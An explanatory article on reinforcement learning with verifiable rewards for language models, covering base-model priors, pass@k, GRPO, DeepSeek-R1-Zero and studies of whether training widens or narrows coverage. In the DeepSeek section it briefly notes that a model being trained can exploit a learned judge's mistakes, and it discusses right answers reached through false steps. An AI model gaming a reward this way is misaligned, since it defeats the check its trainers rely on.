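# Pre-training priors and the verification of intermediate reasoning in reinforcement learning of language models

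## Reasoning chains, base models and rewards for answers

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers first pre-train the network on a very large collection of web pages, books and code, which produces a base model. They usually train it further by instruction tuning, reinforcement learning or both. An instruction-tuned model has been trained on example instructions with good replies. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, a program or a person scores it, and an algorithm changes the network's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

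On a math question, a language model usually writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought (chain for short), and then gives a short final answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores outputs with a program that compares the final answer with a known one or runs the model's code against tests. RLVR can only reinforce what the model already writes sometimes, so the results depend heavily on the base model, as well as on exactly what the program checks.

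### From the next token to the whole chain

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks. A typical vocabulary holds around 100,000 tokens. Given the text so far, the model outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, and pre-training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next in the training text. This objective does not explicitly target reasoning, but the training text includes worked solutions, and a model that predicts them well gives high probability to a next line that follows logically from the one before.

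To write, the computer draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it, runs the network on the longer text, and continues until it draws a marker for the end. Each draw depends on all the earlier ones, so the probabilities multiply. For a question x and a chain z made of the tokens z₁ to zₙ:

p(z | x) = p(z₁ | x) × p(z₂ | x, z₁) × … × p(zₙ | x, z₁, …, zₙ₋₁)

A network trained only to predict the next token also defines a probability for every complete chain, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, three tokens in a row with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 have a combined probability of 0.18. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation both as a series of decisions about single tokens and as one draw from a distribution over whole sequences. A base model's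 prior for a question is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible chains and answers.

The final answer comes after the chain and depends on it. The chance of the right answer a* is therefore a sum over all chains that the model might write:

P(a* | x) = Σ p(z | x) p(a* | x, z)

Each term is the chance of writing a particular chain, times the chance of giving the right answer after that chain. Suppose the question is 17 × 6 and a model only ever writes three chains, with these invented probabilities:

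| Chain | Chance of the chain | Chance of answering 102 after it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 6 = 60, 7 × 6 = 42, 60 + 42 = 102 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.297 |
| 10 × 6 = 60, 7 × 6 = 44, 60 + 44 = 102 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| 10 × 6 = 60, 7 × 6 = 48, 60 + 48 = 108 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.013 |

The products add up to 0.355. Only the chain with 7 × 6 = 42 is sound, meaning its steps are correct and sufficient to establish the answer. Someone who checked only answers would measure 35.5% accuracy and could not tell that about a sixth of the right answers came after bad arithmetic.

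### What the prior buys

Nobody can compute this sum for a real model. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^1000 different chains of 200 tokens, so a program that drew every token uniformly would produce a given chain with probability 10^-1000. Many chains lead to the right answer, but even if 10^500 of them did, the chance of drawing one would be 10^-500, too small for any feasible amount of sampling to find one.

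A pre-trained model, by contrast, starts with some chance of reaching the right answer. Clay and colleagues sampled Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with about 7 billion parameters, on a problem from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. The problem is to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The model gave the right answer, 117, in 3.92% of samples, which is ample for an algorithm that needs a few successes to reinforce.

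The same researchers also deliberately changed the prior. They rewarded models for producing a fixed film quotation, with no partial credit. The base model Qwen2-7B produced the quotation in 3.52% of samples before reinforcement learning and in 99.9% afterwards. In a second run, they first trained the same base model away from the quotation until its rate was 0.00%. Reinforcement learning with the same reward left it at 0.00%. Reciting a quotation is not reasoning, so the experiment is weak evidence about how well a model learns to reason. But because the two runs differed only in the starting probability, it does isolate the mechanism, which is that a response the model never samples never earns a reward.

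### Counting successes with pass@k

Since the sum over chains is out of reach, researchers estimate it by sampling responses and counting the right ones. They often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses has the right final answer. If each response to a question is right with probability p, all k are wrong with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.04, pass@1 is 4%, pass@16 is 48% and pass@64 is 93%. In practice p is unknown. Researchers draw n responses, with n at least k, count the c right ones, and work out how often a random selection of k from those n would contain a right one:

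pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. With two right responses among eight, the estimate of pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%. A benchmark score is the average of these estimates over all questions, so pass@1 is the average accuracy. At large k, the measure roughly indicates coverage, which is how much probability a model gives to successful responses. It counts only final answers, so the chain with 7 × 6 = 44 would count as a success.

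### Rewards, and one step of training

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, and is usually 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A process reward depends on the quality of the chain or of its separate steps. Outcome rewards are easy to compute, because a program can compare two numbers. Process rewards need a judge that can tell a good step from a bad one, and when the steps are written in ordinary prose, that judge is a person or another model.

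Much of the work on RLVR turns rewards into training with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Shao and colleagues, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), proposed it as a cheaper form of proximal policy optimization, an older method that trains a second network, typically of comparable size to the model itself, to predict how much reward a partly written response will earn. GRPO does without the second network. It samples a group of responses to the same question and measures each one against the others. The measure is the advantage:

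advantage = (reward of the response − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Take a group of eight responses, two of them right, and an outcome reward.

1. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, and their mean is 0.25.
2. The two right responses lie 0.75 above the mean and the six wrong ones 0.25 below it. The average squared distance is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) / 8 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433.
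3. Each of the two right responses gets the advantage 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73. Each of the six wrong ones gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.
4. The algorithm changes the weights so as to raise the probability of the two right responses and lower that of the six wrong ones, in proportion to these numbers.

In the simplified form that Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, use for their analysis, the last step follows the gradient

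(1/G) Σ advantage(yᵢ) × ∇ log p(yᵢ | x)

where G is the size of the group, yᵢ is a response and ∇ log p is the direction in which the weights must move to make that response more likely. The full algorithm adds two brakes. It clips the incentive to change a probability very far in one update, and it penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy of itself.

Correct responses are reinforced more strongly when they are rare. If one response out of eight is right, it gets +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If seven are right, each gets +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65.

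The logarithm of a response's probability is a sum over its tokens, and GRPO with an outcome reward multiplies every term of that sum by the same advantage. A false equation in a right response therefore gets the same +1.73 as the decisive step, and nine good steps get −0.58 if an error in the tenth makes the answer wrong. Training can separate good steps from bad ones only by averaging over many responses.

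*DeepSeekMath* also defines a version with process rewards. A reward model scores every step, the algorithm normalizes the scores over the whole group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores of its own step and all later ones. If a response has three steps with normalized scores of +0.8, +0.6 and −1.5, tokens in the first step get −0.1, tokens in the second −0.9 and tokens in the third −1.5. The faulty last step still lowers the advantages of the good steps before it, but its own tokens get the largest penalty.

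The model learns nothing from a group of eight responses that are all right or all wrong, because every reward equals the mean and so every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, and implementations commonly add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by it.) Learning therefore depends directly on the prior. At a success rate of 4%, a group of eight is entirely wrong 72% of the time, a group of 16 about 52% of the time and a group of 64 about 7% of the time. At a success rate of one in a million, nearly every group is entirely wrong, and the computing used to generate it is wasted.

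### Legal moves and invalid steps

Reinforcement learning had some of its best-known earlier successes in board games such as Go, where the reward also usually came only at the end, for winning. Wen and colleagues point out that Go differs from language-model reasoning because every action is valid once the programmers have set up the simulator correctly. The player can make only legal moves, and the simulator computes the true position after each one. A won game may therefore contain weak moves but no illegal ones, and the record of the game proves the win.

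In text generation, the available actions are all the tokens in the vocabulary, and the environment only appends the chosen one. No simulator stops a model from writing 7 × 6 = 44. A chain with an invalid step can still reach the right answer, as the AIME problem about integer pairs illustrates. A sound chain factors the left side into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y), counts 51 integer pairs on one line and 67 on the other, and subtracts 1 because both lines pass through (0, 0), which gives 117. Another chain could wrongly omit (0, 0) from the first line and count 50 pairs there. If it also stated, falsely, that the two lines never meet, it would add 50 to 67 and get 117 as well.

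A program that checks only the answer gives these two chains the same reward. The response with the false claims is a false positive, meaning that its final answer is right but its chain is unsound. Formal proof languages such as Isabelle are closer to Go because a program checks every step, but most training on mathematics uses ordinary prose.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek showed in January 2025 how much an outcome reward could improve a base model. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters. They skipped the usual stage of training on human-written solutions because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

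Its reward gave equal weight to getting the right final answer, or writing code that passed its tests, and to putting the reasoning between the prescribed tags. No part of the reward depended on the content of the reasoning. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 responses each, and training ran for 10,400 steps. A response could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and up to 65,536 late in training.

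On AIME 2024, pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer among 16 responses brought accuracy to 86.7%. The responses grew longer during training, and the model increasingly went back over its own steps and tried alternatives. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the peer-reviewed version in *Nature*, gives the same scores.

More conventional training can produce part of the rise from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek-V3, an instruction-tuned model built on the same base, scored 39.2% on the same test. The remaining gain is still large. Familiarity with the 2024 problems probably doesn't explain it, since the finished DeepSeek-R1, which adds further stages of training, solved 75% of the 2025 AIME, which came out after it was trained.

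Guo, Yang and colleagues themselves attribute a good share of the result to the prior. The 14.8 trillion tokens of pre-training data included a great deal of mathematics and code, and they say this lets the base model generate plausible candidate solutions from which reinforcement learning can select the good ones. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned some of its reasoning from other systems.

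Their failures suggest the same thing. Early attempts with two smaller models, of 7 and 16 billion parameters, brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, as the responses got longer but became repetitive. Models of 32 billion parameters and more did improve. They conclude that the method depends on the capacity of the base model, but size can't be the only factor. In another of their experiments, reinforcement learning took Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialized in mathematics, to 22.3% on the AIME of 2024, against 7.9% for its instruction-tuned version, so a model's training data seems to matter too.

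DeepSeek also tried process rewards and found their benefit too small to justify the extra computation. In general reasoning, a single step is hard to define and its correctness is hard to judge automatically. If a learned model does the judging, the model being trained can exploit its mistakes. Checking answers by rule avoids all three problems and was easy to copy. Wen and colleagues describe a surge of attempts to reproduce and extend the approach, mostly on models of up to 32 billion parameters.

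Under this simple reward, R1-Zero's chains were often hard to read and switched between English and Chinese, which did not lower the reward as long as the answer was right. Such a reward may also leave the reasoning unsound. For the finished DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward for keeping to one language and accepted a slight loss of performance.

DeepSeek-R1 reached a pass@1 of 79.8% and a pass@64 of 90.0% on the 2024 AIME. If it had a 79.8% chance on every question, 64 attempts would practically always include a right answer, and its pass@64 would be close to 100%. Its chances must therefore have varied widely between questions. It almost never solved about a tenth of them, while on others that it often got wrong, repeated sampling still produced a right answer.

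## Right answers found by sampling base models many times

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rise on AIME shows that an outcome reward can make a base model far more accurate on a single attempt (pass@1). This accuracy can rise because the model solves new problems or because it solves the same problems more often. To distinguish these explanations, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave base models and trained models hundreds of attempts at each question. The base model should catch up with more attempts if RLVR only makes rare successes common, but the trained model should stay ahead if it has learned to solve new problems.

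### Trained models lead at first and base models overtake them

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues mostly tested models from SimpleRL-Zoo, an open project that applied GRPO directly to base models and rewarded only correct final answers. The base models were Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The six test sets ranged from GSM8K's grade-school word problems to AIME 2024. Each base model and its trained version got the same instructions, with no worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens. The researchers drew 128 responses per question on some sets and 1,024 on others, including AIME.

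They sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even likelier, and with a top-p of 0.95, which excludes the least likely tokens, roughly those that hold the last 5% of the probability. A chain that needs an excluded token therefore never appears, even if the model gives it some probability.

The trained models were ahead with one sample (k = 1), but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of university-level quantitative questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9% at k = 128.

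Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, and measured it along the way (all figures in percent):

| Training steps | Unseen competition problems, pass@1 | Same, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | Same, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

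The first 150 steps produced most of the gain in accuracy and reduced coverage only slightly. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 on the unseen competition problems by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. On MATH500, an easier set, coverage at first rose slightly with all six training algorithms that the researchers compared. Their statement that base models score higher at large k on every benchmark is therefore a little too strong.

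Average accuracy can rise while coverage falls because training pushes success rates on individual questions towards 0% or 100%. On Minerva, training increased both the number of questions with success rates near 100% and the number at zero. If a base model solves one question 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%, average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, while average pass@256 drops from nearly 100% to 50%. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 questions at least once, while its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

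To test whether the base model could already produce the trained model's reasoning, Yue and colleagues measured the perplexity of the trained model's responses under the base model. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a perplexity of 1.25 corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.8. On two AIME problems, with 16 responses from each model, the trained model's responses had about the same perplexity as the base model's own most typical ones. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model could already have written them.

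A sample of two problems is very small, and perplexity averages over a whole response, so it can hide a rare key idea. In a chain of 1,000 tokens, a single decisive token with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%.

Distillation, which means training a model on chains of reasoning that a stronger model wrote, gave a different result from reinforcement learning. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed clearly above its base model at every k, so the test can detect wider coverage when it exists. However, the distilled model had learned from a much larger model's solutions, while the model trained with reinforcement learning had only its own attempts to learn from.

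Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison in *The Invisible Leash?*, using one base model and one dataset. On Minerva, reinforcement learning scored 40.81% at one attempt, compared with 36.03% for supervised training on written solutions. At 256 attempts, supervised training was ahead by 66.91% to 55.15%.

### Reading the chains

A right answer among 1,024 attempts may be luck, since even blind guesses sometimes match a short answer. To check for this, Yue and colleagues took the GSM8K questions that a model had answered correctly at least once but in fewer than 5% of attempts, and read every reasoning chain that had led to a right answer. The base model had 25 such questions, and 24 of them had at least one correct chain. The trained model also had 25, and 23 of them had at least one correct chain. Wen and colleagues later replied to the crossing curves with CoT-Pass@K, which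 counts a right answer only if it follows a sound chain.

For AIME 2024, they first removed questions that looked guessable. They had the base model answer without writing a chain of thought and dropped every question it got right at least once but in fewer than 5% of tries, which left 18 of the 30. Among the hardest of these, the base model had a correct chain for 5 of 6 questions, not counting a seventh whose chain skipped too many steps to judge. The trained model had a correct chain for 4 of 6.

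These checks show that a base model can write correct chains of thought for questions it rarely gets right, but they cover too few questions to show which model reasons better. If the questions were a random sample of similar ones, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 80% to nearly 100% for 24 out of 25, from about 36% to nearly 100% for 5 out of 6, and from about 22% to 96% for 4 out of 6. The last two intervals overlap so much that a difference of one question could easily be due to chance.

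The checks also don't measure how often right answers were lucky. A question passes if at least one chain is correct, even if 39 others reached the right answer through bad reasoning.

The result also depends on how strictly someone reads the chains. Yue and colleagues give a response from Qwen2.5-7B as an example of a correct chain. The AIME question is about what 900 residents own, and the answer is 73. After several failed attempts, the chain gives 195 + 367 + 562 + 900 as 1924, when it is 2024, and then gives 437 + 2 × 234 as 805, when it is 905. Both numbers are 100 too low, so the errors cancel when the chain subtracts one from the other. The method is right, so a lenient reader might accept the response, but its false steps make it a false positive.

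Code is a cleaner test because the verifier runs the program on a range of inputs, and guessing a program that gives the right output every time is practically impossible. Yue and colleagues saw the same crossing curves on coding problems, which suggests that lucky answers don't explain the whole pattern in mathematics. However, tests can miss bugs, and they check the program rather than the reasoning before it. The coding models had also started from instruction-tuned or distilled models, so the comparison is weak evidence about base models in the strict sense.

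### Longer training and selective gains

Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported wider coverage in ProRL (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for an extended period and tried to keep its responses varied, for example by periodically resetting the reference copy. According to Wu and colleagues' summary of the argument, RLVR can expand coverage substantially except in specialized domains where the base model is already well trained.

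Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, tested the released models with up to 16,384 samples per question. They compared the results question by question with those of the starting model, which had been distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Over 3,404 questions, the second ProRL model solved 48 that the starting model never solved, and failed on 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. When successes are this rare, some differences are inevitable, but chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses.

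Most of the gains, 39 of the 48, were outside mathematics. The first ProRL model kept its lead at the largest number of samples on three puzzle tasks, including BoxNet. On a hard graph-coloring task, it answered 96% of questions correctly in one attempt, against 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, it scored 28% against the starting model's 4% with one attempt, but 30% against 40% with 1,024. ProRL's claim therefore holds for some tasks, but on these tests the losses were larger than the gains overall.

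*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a falling total pass@k can hide real gains. If a model gets one response out of eight right on a question, its estimated pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is practically 1, so more training on that question can't raise it. But that training can still concentrate probability on the chains the model already writes most often, reducing the variety of reasoning that the model needs for other questions.

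In a run that trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through its training set, pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% over the last 15 passes, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some questions that the base model had never solved in 256 samples became solvable during the run, but more questions stopped being solvable.

Chen and colleagues then trained only on questions with no correct answer among eight responses, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This training requires an update that penalizes wrong responses even when the whole group is wrong, which GRPO doesn't do because its advantages would all be zero. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers a similar explanation for the conflicting results, that learning on hard problems can extend coverage while forgetting on easy ones can hide the gain. A single pass@k score can't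 separate the two effects, so *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes also reporting which questions the base model solved but the trained model no longer does.

### A little help from a teacher

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, attacked the zero-advantage problem directly. Each of their three rounds of training has three steps:

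1. They sample each training problem 256 times to find out how many attempts the current model needs.
2. They select 10 problems that it barely solves and 10 that it just fails to solve, and train it on solutions that a teacher model wrote for them.
3. They run GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty, including some at or beyond the model's limit.

Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The starting models left 538 test problems unsolved. Training made 226 of these solvable, but 38 problems that had been solvable no longer were, which left 350 unsolved.

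These gains can't be attributed to the outcome reward alone, because the teacher's solutions came from outside. Some of the starting scores also look too low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B scored 0.0% on AIME 2024 at one attempt, even though DeepSeek distilled it to solve this kind of problem. Qwen3-8B solved 23.3% of the same test within 256 attempts, while the older Qwen2.5-7B solved 40.0%. A limit on response length or trouble with the answer format could produce such scores. In that case, part of the improvement may come from learning to finish an answer in the expected form.

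### The same training with opposite results

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (October 2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-14B-Base and the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 math problems. They counted the questions each model answered correctly at least once in 1,024 samples, before and after training. On the 30 questions of AIME 2025, the count rose from 23 to 25 for Qwen and fell from 20 to 18 for Gemma. On AIME 2024, Qwen's count fell from 27 to 25.

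Qwen's changes come from very few responses. On the two questions it gained, it had no right responses before training, then 24 on one and 1 on the other afterwards. It had 3 right responses on one of the two questions it lost and 1 on the other, and none on either after training. Cheng and colleagues' significance test gives p = 0.5 for each year's set, so neither year's change in the total is good evidence that coverage changed.

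Their other tests show changes that chance can't explain. Qwen gained 12 of 377 programming-contest problems and lost 22 when they added 5,000 coding problems to its training data. On one lost problem, it went from 375 right responses out of 1,024 before training to none afterwards, because every program ran out of time. On one gained problem, it went from 0 to 74. On BoxNet, where Qwen had rarely succeeded, training on mathematics alone raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. ProRL also extended coverage on this task, which fits the view that coverage grows most where the starting model is weak.

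### Rare chains and new chains

A language model gives every token a probability above zero, so a base model gives every finite chain some probability, as Wu and colleagues note. Strictly speaking, then, any "new" chain that appears after reinforcement learning was already possible under the base model but too rare to turn up in its samples.

Sampling can't prove that a chain was absent. The largest success rate at which n responses still all fail at least 5% of the time is about 3/n:

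| Samples, all wrong | Success rate still compatible with them |
|---|---|
| 256 | up to 1.2% |
| 1,024 | up to 0.29% |
| 16,384 | up to 0.018% |

A success rate of 0.29% is high enough to matter in training. About one in 22 groups of 16 responses would contain a right one for GRPO to reinforce. On the AIME question where Qwen went from 0 to 24 right responses, its success rate may well have risen from 0.2% to 2.3%.

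A model can get much better at solving whole problems without learning any new kind of step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) starts from the fact that the chance of completing a chain of steps shrinks exponentially with its length. If a solution needs 30 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the chain in 0.12% of attempts. At 95% per step, it does so in 21%. The model now sometimes solves a problem it almost never solved before, using only steps it could already do. Part of the dispute over RLVR is whether to call this new reasoning.

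Better evidence would compare solution methods by the total probability that the base model gives to all chains using each method. The probability of one exact chain isn't informative, because even a routine solution can be worded in countless ways, each of them improbable. Cheng and colleagues took a step in this direction. They collected 16 responses per model to each of 240 questions and had another language model label the method in each response. After math training, Qwen used an average of 2.66 methods per question, down from 3.24. But 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a method that was missing from the base model's 16 responses to the same question.

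For example, one programming task is to find where one pattern occurs close to another. All 16 of the base model's responses compared the positions pair by pair, while 11 of the trained model's used binary search, which is faster. The difference doesn't show that the method was new, since a method that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from all 16 responses 44% of the time. A stronger test would be to sample thousands of base-model responses to the same questions and look for the method. Researchers could also give the base model the first steps of the trained model's solution and see whether it can finish, or set tasks that rely on skills they taught the model themselves.

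### Predicting the result from the base model's skills

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) used such controlled tasks to study what two measurements taken before reinforcement learning can predict about its outcome. The first is how often the model produces a complete correct solution, and the second is whether it can carry out each component skill when told exactly what to do.

The task uses two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry. Applying F and then G to 48215 gives 82154 and then 12154. Each problem asks for two to four operations in a row, with both F and G among them. The reward requires every intermediate string to be right, so a lucky final answer earns nothing. Qu gave three small models different amounts of supervised training and then applied the same reinforcement learning to each. The table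 shows pass@1 before and after reinforcement learning, on problems held out from training:

| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined problems | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 combined problems | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

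Three models that had learned F and G separately performed each one almost perfectly, but two of them learned nothing from reinforcement learning because they never produced a complete solution. A hundred examples combining F and G were enough for those two to start learning from it.

Qu found that before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those rare successes were apparently enough to start the learning. Gemma had looked like an exception because it improved despite initially failing in all 9,600 responses to the held-out problems.

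Measuring the component skills proved less useful. Some models had practiced F alone but had seen G only inside 300 combined problems. They failed almost every time at G by itself, but reinforcement learning still raised their pass@1 from under 1% to between 17% and 40%. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't yet show that measuring component skills adds information beyond the rate of complete solutions. The tasks are also artificial, and real mathematical problems rarely divide so neatly into skills.

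The rate of complete solutions isn't enough to predict the results of reinforcement learning either. In *RL Starts before RL*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied the same reinforcement learning to the original Qwen3-8B and to a version already trained to match a larger model's next-token probabilities at each point in its own responses. Their pass@64 was almost the same beforehand, at 80.4% and 80.0%, but their average benchmark scores afterwards were 51.90 and 59.18. Dong and colleagues suspect that matching the larger model shifted probability towards better continuations while keeping alternatives open, which pass@k would not reveal.

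## How rare a successful chain can be

In Qu's experiments, a few rare successes were apparently enough for one small model to start learning. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, looked for a way to predict before training which runs will start to learn. They used a toy world where they knew the prior exactly because they had written all the pre-training data.

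### The key and the hammer

Their models play short text puzzles. Obstacles such as a locked chest block the exit from a room, and two tools, such as a key and a hammer, lie beside each obstacle. Normally the key opens the chest 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. If the lock has changed, the key never works and the hammer opens the chest. Every failure produces the same message, "nothing", so a player whose key has failed can't tell bad luck from a changed lock.

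If 5% of locks have changed, Bayes' rule gives the probability that this lock is one of them after k failures of the key:

π(k) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k)

Here 0.2 is the chance that a working key fails. The probability π is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. On the last attempt, the key wins with probability 0.8 × (1 − π) and the hammer with probability π, so the hammer is the better choice once π passes 44%. A player who wants to win should therefore try the key twice and then use the hammer.

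The pre-training data consisted of 9 million games by a scripted player that switched to the hammer with probability π(k). The player hedged by taking the hammer 57% of the time after two failures, although always taking it would have won more often. The researchers trained small GPT-style networks, most with 10.7 million parameters, from scratch on these games alone. The base models hedged almost exactly as the player had, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two.

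The researchers then applied GRPO, with a reward of 1 for leaving the room within a step limit. Training made the model hedge less, rather than simply strengthening its habit of using the key, which wins most games. The hammer's share fell from 22% to 10% after one failure, when the key is still the better bet, and rose from 56% to 77% after two. For locks that change 30% of the time, the hammer is already the better bet after one failure, and its share rose from 67% to 84%.

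These base models tried the hammer often enough for GRPO to reinforce it. To make it rarer, the researchers replaced most of the games with games by a player who kept using the key until it had failed four times, which was too late to matter. In the resulting data, the frequency of switching after two failures ranged from 1 in 23 decisions to 1 in 23,000. Nine of 10 runs with small groups learned to switch at 1 in 23, but none of 90 runs did at 1 in 232 or rarer. Training also reduced the hammer's already low probability by between a quarter and a half, because attempts that won with the key kept earning rewards.

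The researchers tested nine pairings of an obstacle with its usual tool. In 138 of 210 runs, the model learned to switch to the alternative tool for none of the pairings, in 53 for all nine, and in only 19 for some. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the obstacles during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. It had apparently learned a general habit of trying the other tool when the usual one fails. Near the boundary between learning to switch and not learning to, two runs with the same settings could have different outcomes.

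### Counting successful groups

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict which runs would take off, meaning that the model learned to switch on more than half of the nine obstacles. For each training problem, they computed the chance q that a single attempt by the base model switches in time and wins. As with pass@k, the chance that a group of N attempts contains at least one such win is 1 − (1 − q)^N. They added up these chances over all groups in a run to get the expected number of successful groups. Across 400 runs, the chance of taking off was about 10% with 10 expected successful groups, 50% with about 35, and about 90% with 80.

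Suppose 0.2% of attempts succeed and each group has 16 attempts. The chance that a group contains at least one success is 1 − 0.998¹⁶, or about 3.2%, so it takes about 1,100 groups, or nearly 18,000 attempts, to get 35 groups with a success. If only 0.02% of attempts succeed, it takes about 11,000 groups. At a success rate of 4%, it takes only 73.

The number of successful attempts is a worse predictor, because the first success in a group already pushes the model towards the hammer and a second adds little. Among runs with the same total of 102,400 attempts, 9 of 10 took off with groups of 4 or 16, but only 1 of 10 did with groups of 256. With groups of 256, the attempts covered only 400 problems. About 5% of those, or 20, had a changed lock, so at most about 20 groups could succeed with the hammer.

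Showing each of the same 400 problems eight times produced eight times as many groups, and all 10 runs took off, so a repeated problem counts as a new opportunity. With 1,600 problems, 6 of 10 runs took off both at the normal number of training steps and at four times that number, so more steps alone didn't help.

The count also explained why some runs had never found the hammer. With the switch occurring in 1 of every 232 decisions, the researchers did 20 more runs with four or eight times the original budget. The count predicted that 15.1 of them would take off, and 15 did. If the switch were ten times rarer, a run would need about 40 times the original budget to have an even chance of taking off.

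The chance of success can grow during training, which the count leaves out. With groups of 4 and a fixed number of groups, 6 of 10 runs took off when the model saw each problem once, and all 10 did when it saw each one 32 or 64 times. Practice on a problem apparently makes later success on it more likely. Restarting from the base model loses this progress. A single long run took off for 9 of 10 random seeds, but splitting the same budget into eight fresh starts produced a take-off for only 3 of the 10.

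### From the toy world to larger models

The figure of 35 depends on the training recipe. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues varied the recipe in twelve ways and repeated their main tests, for 910 runs in all. Runs with a lower learning rate or a simpler optimizer needed two to three times as many successful groups. Standard GRPO divides the advantage by the standard deviation, but their version didn't. Adding that step raised the requirement by about half. The number of groups was always a better predictor than the number of attempts or distinct problems, but the threshold was hard to predict for recipes outside the range they had tested.

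The experiment was also very small, with models of at most 85 million parameters and a vocabulary of 108 tokens. The researchers wanted to repeat it on OLMo-3-7B, a model pre-trained on real text, but even the final instruction-tuned version won only 60% of the normal games, mostly because it wrote invalid actions, so they couldn't run reinforcement learning on it.

A more serious difference may be that all nine obstacles call for the same skill, so a success on one helps with the others. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), a study of a full-sized language model, found much less sharing. The base model solved 24% of a set of hard training problems within 64 samples. Once it had sampled a solution, training made success more likely only on that problem, though learning to finish a response did carry over to others. If that is typical, adding up successes over a whole training set is too optimistic,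 because each hard problem needs a first success of its own.

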